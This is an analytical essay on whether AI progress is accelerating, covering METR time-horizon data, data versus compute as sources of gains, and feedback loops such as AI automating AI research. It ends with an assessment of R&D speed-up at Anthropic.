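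If that explanation is right, fine-tuning sped up progress mainly where developers directed it. The evidence is thin, though, because the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared. Developers also began using more computing power per answer around the same time, so reinforcement learning may not explain all of the speedup on the other three measures.

A model's time horizon, as METR defines it, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the horizon doubled every 89 days from 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. That is roughly 17-fold growth a year instead of 3.6-fold. But by May 2026 METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks, and put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". We therefore can't use the measure that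 rose most steeply to tell whether progress has sped up again since.

None of these measures is a good test of whether AI is spreading to more jobs. The three that accelerated mostly concern mathematics and programming, where graders are reliable and developers have worked hardest. A model that learned payroll, insurance claims and freight booking could do much more of the economy's work while its ECI score barely moved. Greenblatt's argument was also mainly about software engineering. The straight line is good evidence against a sudden leap in coding during that year, but much weaker evidence against AI rapidly becoming able to do more kinds of work.

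### How much of past progress came from data

Forecasters often divide AI progress into more computing power and "algorithmic progress", by which they mean everything else. Beren thinks most recent algorithmic progress has really been better data. He points to Alibaba's Qwen3, which he says has almost the same design and training setup as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. If he is right, past trends already include the effect of moving from general text to data chosen for particular tasks, which supports Greenblatt's reply.

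Beren says he is relying more on experience than on detailed evidence. His comparison also doesn't hold computing power constant, because Qwen3's training data was larger as well as better. As a fairer test, he proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same computing power, to see whether the new designs or the new data help more.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment of this kind. The researchers took a public model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models with the combinations, and scored them on fairly easy tests. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7.

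They concluded that improvements in data and in models are mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. But independent gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold should multiply to about 44-fold, while the combined gain they report, 1.57-fold a year, comes to only about 15-fold over six years. At least when measured in computing power, the gains from data and models seem to overlap a lot.

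The experiment also covers only pre-training, and most of its data improvements came from filtering the same stock of web pages more carefully. It didn't include expert demonstrations, synthetic data or RL environments. The researchers think careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good. They add that better model designs also made it possible to train at a much larger scale, a benefit their measure doesn't capture.

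Scale could account for much of the remaining progress. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that most efficiency gains in pre-training over the past decade came from a few innovations whose benefits grow with computing power. In an example Ho takes from the study, a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design it replaced at 10^15 calculations. With 30 times more computing power, it was 26 times as efficient. Developers could therefore get steadily larger gains from the same invention by training bigger models. Ho warns, however, that the study extrapolates from small experiments to the scale of real models, which is about five orders of magnitude larger.

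He thinks both explanations are partly right. Models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, and better data explains that more easily than scale does. But much of the new data comes from larger models, as when DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the worked examples for the smaller office-work model. The smaller model's gain looks like the result of better data if we count only its own training compute, but much of it looks like the result of scale once we include the larger model's.

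The same problem arises when a larger model learns more from the same job data. Suppose fine-tuning raises a small model's score on an office test from 40 to 50, and a larger model's from 45 to 70. The total improvement, from 40 to 70, is 30 points. A developer that fine-tunes first will credit 10 of those points to the data and 20 to scale, while one that builds the larger model first will credit 5 to scale and 25 to the data. Both calculations are correct, so there is no single right way to divide the credit.

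Developers could narrow the uncertainty by publishing more about their models before fine-tuning. In *AI #197*, Zvi reports that OpenAI has released figures over time for its base models' perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. If the finished models are improving faster than the base models, fine-tuning is a likely reason. But better pre-training data and more computing power both lower perplexity, so these figures can't separate their effects.

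## Feedback loops that could make the rise accelerate

AI progress would accelerate if each improvement made the next one sufficiently quicker or cheaper. Fine-tuning on economic data could have this effect if models built the tasks they train on, if customers supplied training data by using AI products, or if developers trained AI to do AI research. Whether progress then accelerates depends on how much each round of improvement adds to the next.

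### Models that build their own training tasks

Suppose a developer wants to train a model to check suppliers' invoices against a company's orders. One copy of the model invents the orders and invoices, hides a few discrepancies in them and writes a grader that checks whether an answer identifies them. Other copies attempt the task many times. The developer trains the model on the task unless every attempt fails or nearly every attempt passes. The improved model can then write harder tasks.

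Parts of this process already work. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, training on office tasks written by AI agents raised a small model's GDPval rating by 525 points. But a stronger model supplied the worked examples, and the developer of the world's best model has no stronger model to supply them. In one experiment, Yang had a model write extra pre-training text based on a fixed stock of human text, without help from a stronger model. This improved the model's general abilities rather than its skill at a job.

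Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that human engineers need a few days to build a good new class of environment. AI would therefore need a time horizon of at least 24 hours at 80% reliability to do most of this work alone, which he expected in "maybe like 3 years", or around autumn 2028. He expected AI to help people build mediocre environments well before that, so he saw no threshold at which the loop would suddenly start.

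In May 2026, the best 80% horizon that METR had measured was about three hours. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Faisal doesn't give the success rate. If it is 50%, the 80% horizon is probably still under a working day, because in May the 50% horizon was more than five times as long as the 80% one. At that doubling rate, the 80% horizon would grow from three hours in May 2026 to 24 hours in spring 2027, more than a year earlier than Greenblatt expected.

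Horizons on real work may be growing more slowly. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon for work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. An evaluation has much the same parts as an RL environment, a task and a way to score it, so this is close to a direct test of the loop. But METR's standard may be higher than a developer's, because METR wants evaluations that reveal something new, while a developer can use thousands of routine tasks.

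The grader is the part of the loop most likely to fail. In the invoice example, the grader is reliable because a model planted the errors, so their locations are known. But there is no answer known in advance to whether a company should open an office in Brazil, so the grader has to judge the response and will sometimes be wrong.

Suppose a grader accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If 20% of attempts are correct, about 83% of the accepted answers are correct. If only 2% of attempts are correct, that share drops to 28%, and training mostly reinforces mistakes. To raise it to 90%, the grader could accept only about one wrong answer in 500. A model learns most from tasks near the limit of its ability, where its own grading errors also do the most harm.

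Free tasks might not make training much cheaper either. At the earlier figures of $1,000 for a task and $2,400 for the computing power to train on it, free tasks would let the same budget pay for training on only 1.4 times as many. At Greenblatt's lowest estimate of the computing cost, $10 per task, it would pay for training on about 100 times as many. How much this loop can speed things up therefore depends partly on the computing cost per task.

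### Products that learn from their users

A coding tool such as Cursor can record which suggested edits a programmer keeps and which she deletes. Each decision is a rough score of a suggested edit on real work, and collecting it takes almost no extra effort because she is already doing her job. The company trains on these records and the tool improves. More programmers then use it, for harder work, and produce more records.

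As described earlier, the records cover only work that people already bring to AI, and people sometimes accept bad work. The benefit also shrinks as the product spreads. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal from their work and the next thousand to learn less. He doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed.

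Patel suggests that the gains could follow a power law in the number of copies at work. Suppose each tenfold increase in use halves a product's errors. If use triples every year, errors halve about every two years. Once most potential customers use the product, use cannot grow tenfold again, so progress from this source nearly stops unless the product moves into new kinds of work.

Patel also points out that earlier loops of this kind, such as user engagement with chatbots, did little to reduce competition between AI companies. This is a good reason to doubt that one company will get far ahead of the others. It is weaker evidence about the pace of the whole field, because competition would also stay close if usage data improved every company's models at about the same rate.

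Customers also provide revenue that can buy more data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its model of AI progress, in which better AI raises a developer's revenue and the revenue pays for data and chips that improve the AI further. The paper treats it as self-evident that this already happens within individual companies, but adds that outside investors, not customers, fund most of developers' spending. Anthropic, for example, still spends far more than it earns. The loop therefore depends on investors' expectations, which could collapse while the AI is still improving.

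### Training AI to do AI research

Forethought's case for a rapid takeoff depends on AI speeding up AI research. Forethought expects three broad phases. In the scaling phase, developers continue much as they do now until AI matches people at AI research. In the "software intelligence explosion", AI rapidly improves AI methods inside a data centre while computing power stays roughly constant. In the broad deployment phase, the resulting AI learns thousands of different jobs from data about each one.

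The explosion starts at about the point Forethought calls "AI-human parity", when a company would make as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. Together they would do far more, perhaps the equivalent of ten times the human research labour. If labour and computing power each account for half of research progress, ten times the labour speeds up software progress by a factor of 10^0.5, or about three. Forethought estimates that AI progress as a whole would then be roughly twice as fast.

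Developers wouldn't need data on most jobs before or during the intelligence explosion, because its economic purpose is to find a way of learning that needs no more examples than a person does. Today's language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person ever processes.

Forethought argues that a training method discovered on coding problems could also work in a real office, even though models trained on one kind of work often do badly at another, because a learning algorithm can apply more widely than the networks it produces. AlphaZero, for example, is an algorithm that can learn either chess or Go, though a network trained on chess can't play Go. The transformer, a design developed for text, also turned out to work for images, sound and robot control.

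Developers could test for this kind of transfer by developing a learning method on mathematics and code, then checking whether it can also learn, from little data, to play the online game *World of Warcraft* and use specialised accounting software and awkward government IT systems. The human brain evolved for hunting without any such test, yet people can learn string theory.

The examples show convincingly that learning algorithms can be general, but not that they can learn from little data. AlphaZero needed millions of practice games for each game it learned, and the rules determined who had won. The human brain is the only known learner that is this general and needs so little data. Forethought is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match it. It also considers other routes, including AI that learns within a single long work session, AI that practises on synthetic data, and entirely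 new approaches, and it expects some combination to succeed.

### The paradigm tax

AI may also struggle to learn about its own discoveries. Today's models understand transformers well because people have written millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs about them. When AI invents a replacement, the only writing about it will be a few AI-written papers. Those won't be enough to teach the next model, which will still need far more examples than a person would. AI could therefore match human researchers on existing methods, then fall behind them again when it invents new ones.

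Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax". Developers can address it by having AI generate a large and varied body of material about each new technique, or by making models better at learning from little data. Both take time and computing power that could have gone into further discoveries. Developers might also pass over promising techniques because teaching them to models would take too many resources, which would also slow progress.

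Forethought expects this tax and the human-quality limit on data to slow the explosion, but would be surprised if they more than doubled its length. If AI learns as efficiently as people by the end of the explosion, the year that Forethought allows for automating most work in competitive industries would start then.

One reader of the argument thinks AI may need roughly human sample efficiency before an explosion can start. Researchers need good judgement about which ideas are worth trying, and in a fast-moving field they have to keep updating it from a handful of results. An AI that needs thousands of examples would always be behind. If this reader is right, AI has to learn efficiently before it can start the process that is supposed to discover how to learn efficiently.

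### When a handicap stops the acceleration

Forethought argues that progress could still accelerate despite obstacles like the paradigm tax, because they slow every step by about the same factor. In its example, AI would take four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With a bottleneck, the steps would take six months and one and a half months, so the second would still be four times as fast as the first.

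The same reasoning works for a longer series. Suppose the first step takes 12 months and each later step takes 70% as long as the one before. The total time for all the steps, however many there are, approaches

12 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 40 months

If a handicap makes every step take 50% longer, the first step takes 18 months and the total becomes 18 ÷ 0.3, or 60 months. But if the handicap grows from step to step, it also raises the 70% ratio between each step's length and the previous one's. If it grows by 20% a step, the ratio becomes 0.7 × 1.2, or 84%.

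| Handicap | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total for all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 8.4 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 40 months |
| Constant, 50% | 18 | 12.6 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 60 months |
| Grows by 20% a step | 12 | 10.1 | 8.5 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 75 months |
| Grows by 50% a step | 12 | 12.6 | 13.2 | 13.9 | 14.6 | No limit |

The acceleration disappears once the handicap grows by about 43% a step, because 0.7 × 1.43 is about 1. Beyond that, each step takes longer than the last. For roughly the first two years, the bottom row would be hard to distinguish from a constant handicap, since both begin with steps of 12 to 18 months.

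The paradigm tax could grow if each new method builds on several earlier AI inventions, because developers would have more and more unfamiliar material to teach and human experts would be less and less able to check it. Forethought assumes that every new paradigm starts with the same disadvantage, or that better learning methods eventually remove the tax. Neither assumption has been tested, because AI has not yet replaced the methods that people taught it.

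In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert argues that progress will be closer to linear than exponential, because adding more AI agents and computing power to a problem brings more loss and repetition. He still expects large and disruptive changes within a few years.

Forethought concedes that a shortage of computing power could stop the acceleration. Some improvements in AI methods only help in larger training runs, and MIT FutureTech found that this was true of much of the past decade's progress. If software would have improved half as fast without the growth in computing power, the feedback in an explosion would be half as strong as forecasts assume. Forethought thinks this could "very plausibly" block the explosion, but counts it as a limit on computing power, not on data. That distinction matters little to whether job data can bring a rapid takeoff, because either limit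 could prevent one.

### Patel's objection and learning on the job

Patel doesn't see why anyone who expects transformative AI soon would be enthusiastic about teaching models one skill at a time. People don't need a special training phase for every piece of software they might use. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, there's no point in training them beforehand to use Excel or a web browser, and if they won't, AI that can do most jobs isn't close.

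Patel illustrates the problem with a dinner conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. The researcher replied that image recognition was a textbook problem and that AI could easily be trained to do it. Patel thinks this misses why people are worth hiring. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the next small task will be different again, so building a training pipeline for each task would cost more than it saved. He doesn't think a fixed set of skills learned in advance could automate even one whole job.

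One reply is that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but he thinks most jobs depend heavily on company-specific knowledge, which AI cannot reliably learn.

Others argue that developers only need to train an automated AI researcher, which can then work out how AI should learn on the job. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have worked on without success for most of a century. He also points out that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides. In his view, developers buy such training because they expect models to remain poor at learning on the job.

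This inference from what developers buy is weak. A company can sensibly buy Excel training that earns back its cost within a year even if it expects a better way of learning in three years, and the profits could help pay for the research. The disagreement about the AI researcher is more serious. A reader of Patel's essay argues that AI doesn't have to learn like a person to speed up human research. If AI could do nearly all the coding and much of the analysis, the remaining 5 to 15 years of work might shrink to 1 to 3 years, which would take a fivefold speed-up.

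The same reader suggests that many copies could make up for slow individual learning. Suppose AI needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person who learns a job in three years. Ten thousand copies could gather those 3,000 years of experience in less than four months. They could also report which skills they lacked, and other copies could build environments to teach them. This would combine the loops from self-built tasks and usage data, but it only works for jobs that thousands of copies can practise at once. The reader notes that AI couldn't learn to win a war this way, because there aren't a thousand wars for it to learn from.

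Patel expects that within a decade or two AI will be able to learn on the job as people do, and he thinks the effects will be enormous. He expects progress towards it to be gradual, with companies quickly copying each other's advances. If he is right, collections of narrow skills could remain commercially important for years, even if better learning methods eventually make them obsolete.

### How strong the research loop is now

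Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong the feedback from AI to AI research must be before progress accelerates by itself, without more researchers or computing power. The strength of the loop is the product of three quantities:

loop strength = (gain in efficiency from research effort) × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points gained from efficiency)

Progress accelerates by itself when the strength of the feedback loop is above 1. That strength is the product of three quantities: how fast efficiency grows relative to research effort, how much each additional ECI point raises research productivity, and how many ECI points a gain in efficiency adds. Efficiency here means how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. Research effort and efficiency have each roughly tripled every year, so the first quantity is about 1. Tripling efficiency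 adds about 7 ECI points, so the third is about 6.5 points per unit of natural log. For progress to accelerate, the second must therefore be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional ECI point must make research about 15% more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's engineers estimated that its Claude models made them four times as productive while the models gained about 16 ECI points. Dividing the natural logarithm of 4 by 16 gives 0.087, or about 9% per point. Multiplying that by 6.5 gives a loop strength of 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, but they also think the effect of each additional point is growing. In a research note from METR (2026), two of the economists call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

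A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress. At a strength of 0.56, each unit of progress leads to another 0.56 units, which lead to about 0.3 more, and so on, for a total of about 2.3. If the number of people and the amount of computing power kept growing at their usual rates, progress would eventually be about 2.3 times as fast as it would be without the feedback. So a doubling of the pace would not by itself show that an explosion has begun.

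Several loops together can also cross the threshold when none could alone. In a simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), growth became explosive within six years if AI did all software research and just 5% of the work in other parts of the economy. But the simulation starts with software research fully automated, which no company has yet achieved.

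The developers' own figures are rising fast, though most measure activity more than results. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding assistants grew 100-fold in six months. Anthropic's comparison of research decisions is a better indicator. Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

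In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under twofold and said it was plausible that the overall speedup had passed twofold.

METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded in November that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Progress on Anthropic's version of the ECI was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other analyses of the data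 gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities or because its newer models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But the public can't check how much of the speed-up came from better training data, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the redactions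 on the grounds that the details would help other companies go faster.

Forethought expected the pace of AI progress to double around when AI could match a company's researchers without their help. Anthropic seems to have reached that pace earlier, since its staff still use AI mainly as an assistant. Either AI assistance speeds up progress more than Forethought expected, or the index overstates the gain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also saw no sign that a shortage of data, computing power or new methods would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion.

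In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. At Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15% per ECI point, a doubling corresponds to about 4.5 points. If the newest internal model is less than 4.5 points above Mythos 5, the latest gain could have been large enough to sustain an acceleration. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff answered them with little thought and a faster engineer doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

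The research loop could also speed up AI research without helping much with other jobs. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help improve AI methods, from "broad" ones, which are useful across the economy. The loop can continue even if only the narrow ones improve. AI may also speed up only some parts of the research. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power in training, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Total use falls from 100 units to 55, which makes training about 1.8 times as efficient. Further improvements to that process alone can't make training more than twice as efficient as it was at the start. Progress would speed up, then slow until AI could improve the other process too.

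A narrow acceleration could still spread. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI built to improve benchmark scores might discover a much more efficient way of learning, which would help with every kind of work. Without such a discovery, a company that had doubled the pace of its AI research would still need separate data to teach its models to handle insurance claims.
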